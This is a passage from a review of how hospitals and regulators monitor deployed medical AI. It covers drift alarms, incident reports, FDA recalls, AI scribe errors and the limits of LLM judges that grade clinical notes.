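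The team saw from the weekly counts that the nerve-fibre and prostate algorithms had stopped running. In both cases it first checked whether images were still reaching the algorithm, and found the renamed image series and the architecture change described earlier. It repaired the routing for the nerve-fibre algorithm and retired the prostate algorithm.

Both failures would have been almost invisible in the total number of runs. The 17 algorithms together run more than 10,000 times a week, but one, which measures body composition, accounts for nearly 80% of those runs. The nerve-fibre and prostate algorithms average 29 and 32 runs a week, so losing either would lower the total by about 0.3%.

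The team also counts how often radiologists accept, reject or send back a result. This count jumped for the body-composition algorithm because one new user wanted the kidney-stone results and was clicking on the wrong ones. Accepted results can enter the patient's record, so the team explained the mistake and improved its training materials.

Staff tickets were essential in a fourth case. An algorithm that outlines the arteries of the head and neck kept crashing on some scans, so the specialists who normally correct its outlines had to draw them from scratch, and their median time rose from 19 minutes to 44. They filed tickets, but each crash looked different. The running average of the failure rate was little help either, because it stayed below 5% while the monthly rate climbed through much of 2024.

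At the annual review, the team found that many of the crashes involved a new type of CT scanner. Further analysis showed that the problem was the scanner's images, which were often very large or had very thin slices, rather than the scanner itself. The algorithm could work on one of these images for over an hour before failing. The team stopped sending the algorithm images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and developed a new model to handle the differences between scanners.

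In all four cases, an algorithm didn't run, crashed or had its results misused. Cook and colleagues describe no case in which automated monitoring caught a model that kept running but gave worse answers. They rely mainly on staff tickets to find such errors. For three algorithms, they also save the outlines that specialists corrected, which can serve as a reference standard. They report that monitoring finds problems earlier, but give no detection times from before and after 2024.

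### FAMOS at two NHS sites

Most hospitals buy their AI and can't inspect it as closely as Mayo can. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a monitor designed for purchased products. The researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on 898 archived X-rays at one NHS site and 564 at another. The images stayed inside each hospital, and only summary results went to a central dashboard. At least one author is affiliated with Newton's Tree, the company that makes the monitoring platform, so this is partly a vendor's study of its own product.

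FAMOS monitored the inputs by converting each X-ray into a set of numbers and measuring their distance from the average. At site 1 it marked 78 of the 898 X-rays as outliers, and about nine in ten of these had a quality problem, such as poor positioning. The number of outliers means little because the researchers set the threshold close to the 90th percentile of the same X-rays. The monitor would have marked nearly a tenth of them whatever their quality.

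FAMOS tracked the tools' outputs with a cumulative-sum chart for each finding, adjusted for age and sex, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. Most findings were stable. One tool began reporting one finding more often than expected and two others less often, and the second tool reported more masses in the centre of the chest. Some of these signals may be due to chance, because each chart had about a 5% risk of a false alarm and the researchers did not correct for running many charts. At that rate, a hospital with 80 stable charts should expect about four false alarms.

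Eight readers, four at each site, also accepted or rejected the AI's output on 180 X-rays each, over ten sessions in three months. At site 1, agreement with the AI started at about 72% and did not rise. At site 2, the fitted trend had a statistically significant rise, from about 70% to a little over 80%, but no reader crossed the limits of their own chart.

Luis and colleagues write in their abstract that this suggests "evolving automation bias", but agreement could also have risen because the readers were learning when the AI was right. They acknowledge that the study had no reference standard to distinguish the two explanations. They also did not balance the difficulty of the X-rays between sessions. The readers at site 2 were senior trainees who fitted the task around clinical work, while those at site 1 were mostly experienced radiographers with dedicated time. Fatigue or haste could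 therefore have contributed. If experts checked a sample of the accepted outputs from the first and last sessions, they could tell whether readers were accepting more errors.

FAMOS deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the team extracted the data for site 2 too late, so the input and output results cover only site 1. Deleting data this soon would be a serious weakness in a hospital, because an investigation can easily start more than a month after a fault begins.

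The study shows that such a monitor can run inside two hospital networks and deliver results within 20 seconds on average. It doesn't show how reliably the monitor detects a fault, because nobody knew whether the tools' behaviour had changed. Feeding the monitor X-rays with a known fault would be a good next test.

### MedLog and the record behind an alarm

An alarm is of little use if nobody can reconstruct the model's inputs and outputs. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record for every use of a medical model. Its nine fields are a header (time and identifier), the model and its version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the intermediate workings, the outputs, the later outcome and any feedback.

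In one pilot, MedLog recorded 223,840 predictions for 212 patients in an intensive care unit in Bern. The predictions came from BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. These early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. The hospital decided to withhold alarms during that hour.

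The log also showed a fault that nobody at the bedside had reported. BEACON uses lactate, a blood test that helps show whether circulation is failing. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate result was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model apparently treated the lack of a recent test as a sign that doctors weren't worried, and the low score could easily have reassured them.

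BEACON's developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it minor, but they had excluded times when lactate or blood-pressure readings were missing. A chart of average scores might not have shown it either. To find it, the researchers needed each score together with the age of the test result and the patient's later outcome.

Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could produce gigabytes to terabytes of data per hospital per day, much of it sensitive. They suggest keeping summaries longer than detailed records. They also warn that staff could improve the recorded figures by changing what they log instead of improving care.

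### A blood test that changed

The same paper describes an input alarm at Clalit, a health service in Israel. Clalit uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will need hospital care in the next year, so that nurses can follow them up. In March 2023 its laboratories switched to a new test kit for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme in the blood. In mid-2023 the monitor detected a change in the recorded values, and an investigation traced the change to the new kit.

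Clalit then simulated the effect on the predictions by running the model with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, nearly 10% of patients would have had a risk score off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% would have had a score off by more than 1 percentage point.

The monitor therefore worked, but the change it found barely affected the predictions. Noori and colleagues note that the change could have mattered more if the model had relied more heavily on this test. Before deployment, a hospital can estimate each input's effect by shifting it by a plausible amount and measuring how far the predictions move. It can then set strict limits only for the inputs that substantially affect the predictions.

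### Whether an input alarm means lost accuracy

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared drift alarms with a model's measured accuracy, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at three hospital sites near Toronto before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their detector, which combined features of the images with the model's outputs, raised a delayed alarm during the first wave, but the model's AUROC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed.

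Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. For a hospital deciding whether to repair a model, the more important result is that a drift alarm didn't mean the model had become worse on average. But an average can hide a real loss. In simulated changes to the patient mix, accuracy for individual findings varied more than average accuracy did.

Their detector was also more sensitive to changes in some age groups than in others. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. With 4,000 images, it could detect a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A small hospital might take months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

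In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) found a closer link between alarms and lost accuracy. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death within two weeks. Their detector compared the model's predictions for different groups or periods and did not need data on who had died. The shifts it found were associated with lower accuracy, overall or in some groups of patients. For example, after changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.

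Upgrading a third test, troponin, to a more sensitive version caused no detectable shift. In these records, a change in doctors' ordering habits affected the model more than a change in the test itself. This fits the finding about lactate in Bern and suggests that hospitals should monitor how often doctors order each test as well as its results.

The size of the change probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, researchers abruptly switched a model to X-rays from another manufacturer's machines, another age group or another department. Accuracy fell each time, and their detector responded most strongly to the change of manufacturer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* reports that control charts can detect a switch from adults' to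 children's chest X-rays. Gradual changes in the mix of patients are harder to detect, partly because, as *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* points out, hospitals may not record the characteristic that matters.

### Confidence case by case

Drift monitors describe groups of scans, but a radiologist also wants to know whether to trust the AI on a particular scan. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a monitor for this at Stanford, described in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*. They trained five models of different designs to detect bleeding on head CT scans, then counted how many agreed with the monitored product on each scan. The monitor needs only the product's answer, so it works on commercial software whose inner workings are secret.

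They tested it on 2,919 scans with an FDA-cleared bleed detector:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The detector was wrong on 9% of scans when all five models agreed with it and on 35% when at least one disagreed, so agreement is some evidence that the detector is right. But all five models also agreed with 138 of its 592 errors (23%). These were mostly very faint bleeds or features that closely resemble blood, which a radiologist could also struggle with. On such scans, the monitor would make a wrong answer seem more credible.

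The monitor was better at catching the detector's false alarms than its misses. When 5% of patients had a bleed, warnings about scans the detector had flagged could improve accuracy on those scans by 38% in relative terms, with unnecessary warnings in 0.14% of cases. For scans the detector had called clear, the possible improvement was 0.41% and the rate of unnecessary warnings was 1.4%. These gains depend on radiologists fixing the error whenever a warning is correct, which the study didn't test.

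The main drawback is the need for labelled data. The team trained its models on 18,370 scans, although the benefit began to level off at around 10,000. A monitor for another disease would need its own labelled data. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that performance differed between sexes, age groups and racial groups. It suggests requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. This could spread the cost over many hospitals, but an independent body would still need to check the results.

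### Formal tests and alarm fatigue

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that current monitoring is too sporadic and informal. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a post-deployment surveillance plan. In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether its data have changed. If the data have changed, it tests whether accuracy has fallen by more than a preset tolerance, and then looks for the patients most affected.

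A formal test has a known false-alarm rate, and a tolerance fixed in advance stops a hospital or vendor from deciding afterwards that a bad result was acceptable. Dolin and colleagues prefer this kind of testing to letting a model learn continuously, which requires a steady supply of diagnoses and leaves no fixed version to audit.

The main objection to formal drift tests is that they can produce many alarms that don't matter. If a model flags 10.0% of 100,000 scans one year and 10.3% the next, the difference is statistically significant but probably unimportant. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that runs ten weekly tests on each of 17 algorithms, all at the 5% level, should expect eight or nine false alarms a week even if nothing has changed. Staff who investigate that many will probably stop taking them seriously.

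Small samples cause false alarms too. In Bern, a cumulative-sum chart tracked the gap in BEACON's accuracy between male and female patients. The chart briefly crossed its warning limit in February 2026, probably because each 18-day period included few patients.

Statistical methods can limit false alarms when many tests are run, usually by making each test less sensitive. A more practical method, proposed in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025), raises an alarm only if accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount in a group of at least a chosen size. This reduces alarm fatigue, but the method needs verified outcomes, so it doesn't reduce the work of finding out who was ill.

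Formal testing makes most sense for accuracy, where a hospital may have to decide whether to switch off a model based on few verified cases. Simpler checks are often enough for inputs and outputs. For example, Mayo could see that an algorithm had stopped running without a significance test. Neither Mayo nor the FAMOS team reports how many alarms staff had to investigate, how many were false or what the work cost, so it is unclear how much monitoring an ordinary hospital can afford.

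### Scheduled and triggered retraining

If monitoring reveals a loss of accuracy, the manufacturer may retrain the model. Retraining can follow a fixed schedule or happen only when an alarm triggers it. Scheduled retraining is easy to plan and doesn't depend on a detector that might miss a gradual change. However, it also replaces models that are working well, and each new version needs testing and may learn from records that the old one distorted. Triggered retraining avoids unnecessary updates, but it can come too late or follow a false alarm.

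Subasri and colleagues simulated scheduled updates every 7 to 60 days and triggered updates that used either recent records or all records to date. They report that triggered updates significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic. Their model predicted deaths in hospital, which every hospital records promptly. A manufacturer of a bleed detector would first have to pay experts to determine which new scans show a bleed.

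Retraining can also be the wrong repair. Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts unplanned readmissions from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients, and its accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points. Their method pointed to the number of past emergency visits, which they found the two hospitals extracted differently from their records. After they corrected the extraction, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any group. Retraining might have hidden the mistake by fitting the model to the wrong number.

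In a non-medical example, researchers took a Nebraska model that predicts public health insurance coverage and applied it in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.73, while retraining it only for the affected group, using the variables that had changed, raised it to 0.75. In one group, the general update scored only 0.42, worse than chance, compared with 0.66 for the targeted update. The researchers chose that group because the general update did badly there, and the estimates are imprecise. Still, a hospital could make the same check before accepting an update.

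When an alarm goes off, hospitals should therefore look for the cause first. Most of the documented repairs were changes around the model, such as a new routing rule at Mayo or the muted first hour in Bern, and hospitals can often make these themselves within days. Retraining is justified when verified cases show a real loss of accuracy that such repairs can't fix.

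## Surveys, incident reports and recalls

The hospitals that have published monitoring records are mostly large academic centres with their own AI staff. Surveys give a rough picture of what other hospitals do, and incident reports and recalls show which faults reached a regulator.

### What hospitals say they check

The American Hospital Association regularly surveys US hospitals about their information technology. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites an analysis of survey data by Nong and colleagues (2025), in which 61% of hospitals using predictive models evaluated the models' accuracy on local data and 44% checked them for bias. Well-resourced health systems did so more often than rural hospitals and hospitals in deprived areas. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (2025) also found that local evaluation was limited.

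Even the hospitals that report checking their predictive AI may not be checking much. In the survey described in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025), respondents estimate what proportion of their hospital's predictive AI it has evaluated on its own data for accuracy, for bias and through monitoring after go-live. The researchers count a hospital as doing a check if the check covers most or all of its models. A hospital that tested eight of its ten models once, two years ago, would count as checking accuracy, and so would one that audits all ten every month. These questions don't cover what the checks found or whether anyone acted on them.

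One person answers the survey for the whole hospital and may not know what each department does. Richwine and colleagues report that 55% of hospitals responded in the 2025 round. The researchers weighted the answers to represent hospitals of every size and type, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that neither check their models nor answer surveys. The true share of hospitals that check their models could therefore be lower than the surveys suggest.

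Interviews are better at showing why hospitals don't monitor AI. In Chow and colleagues' 2024 interviews, ten radiologists were not yet monitoring it, mostly because their projects were still under evaluation, which is a reasonable explanation for a tool not yet in routine use. But everyone interviewed had experience with AI or an interest in it, so ordinary departments were probably no further ahead in monitoring it.

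The most common complaint was a lack of time and staff. One radiologist had done the work unpaid and without having the hours recognised. The same radiologist said that many NHS trusts had no AI committee and didn't know who should sit on one. Another said that nobody had defined an "AI adverse event", so it was unclear what to report to the vendor or how. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 guidance answers some of these questions, but it can't fix the staff shortage.

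### ECRI's survey of safety leaders

ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit that investigates problems with medical devices, published a survey of 124 people in August 2026. Most were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

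The 35% were unsure whether they had encountered any wrong AI output in a year, even one that never reached a patient. This may be the survey's most useful result. Safety leaders rely largely on what clinicians report to them, so some of the 34% who had seen no errors may work at hospitals where nobody noticed the errors or passed them on.

The 9% is a share of respondents, not of patients or AI outputs, so someone who knew of one harmful error counts the same as someone who knew of fifty. Many of the errors may not have involved diagnosis, because respondents most often encountered ambient scribes (37%), which draft notes from a recorded consultation, followed by decision support in the health record and language-model assistants (31% each).

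### The FDA's adverse-event database

The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The law requires manufacturers, importers and hospitals to file reports, and clinicians and patients can file them voluntarily. Each report describes one event in free text, classes it as a death, an injury or a malfunction, and records when and where it happened and who reported it.

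Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the database for reports on 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared through the 510(k) route. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, of which 857 described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths.

Two products accounted for 63% of the reports. One identifies microbes grown from patients' samples (319 reports), and the other is a home blood-glucose monitor that works with a phone app (275). The top four product codes accounted for 82%. (The paper's text attributes more than 98% to fewer than five devices, which doesn't match its table.) The database therefore contains very little about most of the AI that radiologists and ward staff use.

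A large number of reports doesn't mean a product is bad. Babic and colleagues suggest that these two manufacturers may simply be more diligent about reporting. Many of the glucose-monitor reports described user mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Reports on AI devices were also less complete than reports on devices in general:

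| Field | Missing, AI devices | Missing, devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The 65% comes from the paper's counts, though its text gives 73%.) The missing locations matter most for diagnostic AI, which can work well at one hospital and badly at another. If an investigator knew that ten reports about a bleed detector all came from one hospital, they would first check that hospital's scanners and routing. Without locations, the reports would seem to show a general weakness in the model.

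The event types can also mislead. Both people who died used the glucose monitor, but according to the reports, one death was unrelated to the device and nothing indicated that the other was connected to it. In another case, a patient whose heart-scan analysis was negative later had serious chest pain and needed urgent care. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the wrong result to one of its analysts rather than to the software, so retraining the model would not have prevented the error.

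### Errors that fit no category

A wrong classification is often not a malfunction in the FDA's sense. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This isn't necessarily an error, because one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. If the device gives an 80% estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly miscalibrated, but someone has to review all 100 cases together to see this.

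The reporting system handles one patient at a time. If 70 clinicians each see one of the healthy patients, each has seen something that should happen a fifth of the time, so none has a reason to file a report. Drift is hard to report for the same reason, as is poor accuracy in one group of patients. Doctors who find a triage tool useless and start to ignore it don't file reports either.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report to the FDA every quarter on a device's performance and on any changes to its training data or conditions of use. This would suit diagnostic AI better than single-event reports. They acknowledge that the main weakness is that conditions can change without the manufacturer's knowledge. In the Royal College's case of the upgraded mammography machines, for example, the AI vendor would have needed the hospital to tell it about the upgrade.

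Near misses are also rare in the reports. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described harm, 9% described consequences for the delivery of care and only 4% described near misses. Clinicians caught many of the AI's errors in the experiments described earlier, so caught errors should be far more common than harmful ones. People probably seldom report the errors they catch, especially since American hospitals have no duty to report them.

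### Recalls

Recalls show which faults led a manufacturer to act. Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

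Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found fewer recalled devices on nearly the same list, 43 of 903 (4.8%). Their data ended three months earlier, which probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The two research teams may also have matched recalls to devices differently.

Both studies found more recalls among devices without reported clinical testing. Ren's figures are:

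| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Testing on real patients plausibly finds faults before a device goes on sale. But the threefold difference probably overstates the effect, because devices with and without studies differ in other ways. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for these differences, devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes both no effect and a large one.

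The type of product had a clearer effect. Of the devices that combine software with hardware, 12.1% were recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. A recall of a scanner with built-in AI may have nothing to do with the AI, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail. The most common problems reported for the recalled devices involved how people used them (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). These problems were identified from incident reports and safety notices, so they are not necessarily the reasons for the recalls.

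The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and half of the recalls came between 263 and 1,092 days after authorisation. The true median is probably longer because many devices were still new when the study ended. A device authorised in 2023 could be counted only if it was recalled quickly.

Ren and colleagues also searched for incident reports in MAUDE and for manufacturers' safety notices in 18 European countries. They found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search relied on product names, so it may have missed some reports. Even so, public reports would have given no warning of about half the recalls. The manufacturers presumably learned of those faults from their own tests or customers' complaints.

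Reports were still informative about recalls. Manufacturers recalled 21 of the 77 devices with a report or notice (27%), but only 22 of the 826 without one (2.7%).

Recalls also leave out most software changes. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had a software version update. In the earlier count, 2% of AI devices had reported updates with new data. Both figures can be right, since a new version may only fix a bug or support another scanner. Together they suggest that manufacturers change their products much more often than they retrain the models.

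### The TruDi reports

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of reports about AI-enabled devices, which Tuoi Tre News reprinted as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Its main example was the TruDi Navigation System, which assists surgeons during sinus operations and is not a diagnostic device. According to the article, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the device's maker added AI in 2021, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterward.

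The reports allegedly include a leak of fluid from around the brain and two strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries. According to Patsnap Synapse, Integra, the system's maker, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury. According to Aaj TV's *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports*, Acclarent, which added the AI, also denies the allegations and says it only distributed the device.

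The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that the AI caused harm. If surgeons had used TruDi about nine times as often each year, the number of reports per operation would have stayed the same. That much growth is possible for a fairly new product, and publicity may also have prompted more reports. To settle the question, investigators would need the number of operations in each period and records comparing the instrument positions the software showed with the actual positions.

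### Why few reports don't mean few errors

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found adverse-event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, both lower than for devices without AI that took the same regulatory route. It would be a mistake to conclude that AI devices are safer. The number of reports depends on four things:

Reports = uses × error rate × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

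MAUDE contains only the result. Take two invented products that read the same kind of scan:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans a year | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 10% |
| Errors | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors noticed (10%) | 2,000 | 500 |
| Errors reported (1% of those noticed) | 20 | 5 |

Product B is wrong five times as often as Product A but has a quarter as many reports. If a regulator knew how many scans each product had analyzed, it could calculate 20 reports per million scans for A and 100 for B, and would correctly investigate B first.

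Even with the number of scans as a denominator, report rates can mislead if users differ in how many errors they notice and report. If B's users reported only one in 500 of the errors they noticed, B would have one report, or 20 per million scans, the same rate as A. An AI whose errors are mostly misses could look safer than one whose errors are mostly false alarms, because clinicians notice misses less often. Measuring the error rate itself requires checking a sample of cases against a reference standard.

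Hospitals that have done this have found far more errors than the database would suggest. The Danish audit of the bleed detector counted 211 errors at one hospital in three months. At that rate, the hospital would take a little over 13 months to pass 943 errors, the total number of reports for all 823 devices over 14 years. The two numbers measure different things, since most of the 211 errors were false alarms that a radiologist could dismiss and that the law would not require anyone to report. But the comparison shows how little the FDA learns about a model's everyday performance.

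Audits can also make diagnostic AI look worse than it is. A hospital is more likely to examine a model that its staff distrust, and a surprising failure is easier to publish than a check that finds no problems. Not all the results are bad, as the tests of the redesigned sepsis model showed. A fair estimate of how often diagnostic AI fails would require audits at randomly chosen hospitals, using the same method at each.

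### ECRI's network and its FDA contract

Two new American efforts aim to fill some of these gaps. In August 2026, ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken reports on medical devices since 1972, to errors and near misses involving AI. Clinicians and hospitals can report confidentially and for free. ECRI's staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they find a safety risk, they warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

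ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference that the network had begun receiving AI reports by November (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). The promise of a reply may encourage people to keep reporting, and an investigator can ask for the details that MAUDE reports lack. But the network depends on someone noticing an error and choosing to report it, and it doesn't count how often hospitals use each product.

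The second effort could supply that count. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit US hospitals to an advisory group until March 2027, analyse 12 months of post-deployment data, and then publish interactive dashboards and independent evaluation reports. Yesil gives no date for the dashboards, but if the 12 months begin only when recruitment ends, the data won't be complete until spring 2028.

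If hospitals supply the project with only incident counts and totals of use, its dashboards will show reports per scan, with the weakness described above. If hospitals also have experts re-read a sample of cases, the dashboards could show sensitivity and specificity at each site, which no public American source does now for most products. Hospitals that volunteer will probably have more staff and better monitoring than average, so the results may reveal little about the rural hospitals that check their models least.

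Professional bodies have started registries that could help. Chow and colleagues describe Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology registry intended to track the performance of imaging AI across the United States. The Royal College's British registry records where hospitals have installed AI. When Chow and colleagues wrote, it was voluntary and held no performance data, but a list of installations would at least help show how widely hospitals use each product.

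None of these projects can switch off a faulty model. Schabacker advised hospitals to decide, before installing a device, how they will detect its failures and who has the authority to take it out of use. He also questioned how much protection a human reviewer provides if the hospital never measures how often reviewers catch serious errors.

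## Language models in hospitals

When a language model writes about a patient, a clinician has to compare the text with its source and decide whether it is correct, complete and safe. There is no single right answer to check it against, because two good summaries of the same patient can differ in every sentence. An imaging AI, by contrast, usually gives an answer that someone can mark right or wrong, such as "bleed" or "no bleed".

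Clinicians can do this for only a small share of the text. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites one vendor whose scribe software drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week.

Many of these products also run on a general model from another company, which may update or withdraw it. The product's answers can therefore change even when neither the hospital nor the product's maker has altered anything, and its name and screen stay the same.

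A hospital can test a language model fairly well if the model's task is fixed. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a system at Stanford that gives language models access to patients' records. ChatEHR automates seven tasks, such as finding patients who may qualify for hospice care. For each new task, staff collect test cases with answers checked by clinicians, and they rerun the test whenever a supplier updates or retires the model. But ChatEHR also has a chat window where clinicians can ask anything, and no test prepared in advance could cover all their questions, which fell into 849 groups of medical tasks.

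### Comments on an AI scribe

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments that physicians in a large US hospital system typed into a scribe app about particular notes. From June 2024 to October 2025, 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 encounters and left 467 comments, fewer than one per hundred encounters. One physician wrote 151 of the comments, and 415 physicians wrote none.

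The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings. They read the groups, removed those that were positive, uninformative or unrelated to safety (77 comments), and ran the software again on the other 390.

| Group | Comments | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 (18%) | Misspelled drugs, wrong doses, unclear instructions |
| Sleep medicine | 67 (17%) | Missing symptoms, missing phone number of the sleep centre |
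| Wording | 61 (16%) | Misspelled names, wrong pronouns |
| Discussions | 59 (15%) | Missing risks and benefits of surgery, missing diagnoses |
| Mistaken identity | 37 (9%) | Statements credited to the wrong person |
| Formatting | 34 (9%) | Information in the wrong part of the note |
| History, assessment and plan (two groups) | 60 (15%) | Missing diagnoses, problems nobody had discussed |

The medication errors are probably the most worrying, because another doctor may later rely on the note when prescribing. Some of the other complaints have little to do with safety, so 390 is not a count of dangerous errors. The group sizes depend heavily on who chose to comment. The sleep-medicine group seems to come mostly from one specialist, so it doesn't show that the scribe is worse at sleep medicine than at anything else.

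The comments can't show how often the scribe makes mistakes, because a physician can correct a note and sign it without telling anyone. An audit of other notes gives some idea of how many mistakes the comments may miss. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to check the resulting 565 notes against the transcripts. They confirmed at least one failure in 31% of the notes. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone.

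If 31% of the hospital system's notes also had a failure, there would be about 15,700 flawed notes, or 34 for every comment. The comparison is rough because the audited scribes had no access to patients' records. Access would have prevented some of the errors, and without those errors the rate was 25%.

Feedback is more likely to reveal what an AI scribe left out than what an AI missed on a scan, because the physician was at the consultation. Many of the comments were about missing information.

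Ratings are even less informative than comments. About 5% of ChatEHR's users rate its answers. Two thirds of all ratings are positive, as are 73% of those for summaries of a patient's history. Shah and colleagues also used software to compare the claims in 719 summaries with the patients' records. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half of the summaries had one such claim or none. Clinicians may have thought some of these errors too small to matter, or they may not have checked for them. The software checked only the claims in each summary, so it couldn't count important facts that the summary omitted.

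### AI judges

Hospitals and vendors increasingly use an *AI judge*, a model that grades another AI system's output against stated criteria. To grade an AI scribe's note, the judge typically receives the transcript, the note and a *rubric*, a list of criteria that clinicians helped write. Clinicians grade a modest sample of notes, and the team adjusts the judge until its grades are close to the clinicians' grades. The judge then grades thousands more notes by itself.

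Using a language model to evaluate an AI's answers can work well on a narrow task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) reports that an LLM judge at the Mayo Clinic agreed with physicians on 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges in which patients asked an AI about their procedures.

Other judges have done much worse at catching unsafe answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI advice on treating children, in which the judges agreed with physicians when rating safety on a graded scale, but passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe when they had to choose between pass and fail.

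LLM judges are particularly bad at noticing omissions. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of notes, each with an intact note and a copy containing one error. The copy was missing a fact in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in the other 202. They tested eight judge designs on nearly all the pairs. The judges scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with a missing fact (counting ties as half; guessing would give 50%).

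A judge's task is harder in ordinary use because it doesn't have the intact note for comparison. The design that did best on the pairs flagged 8.3% of single notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of complete notes, so a flag was little evidence that a fact was missing. Omissions are likely harder to detect than invented sentences because they leave nothing in the note to check against the transcript.

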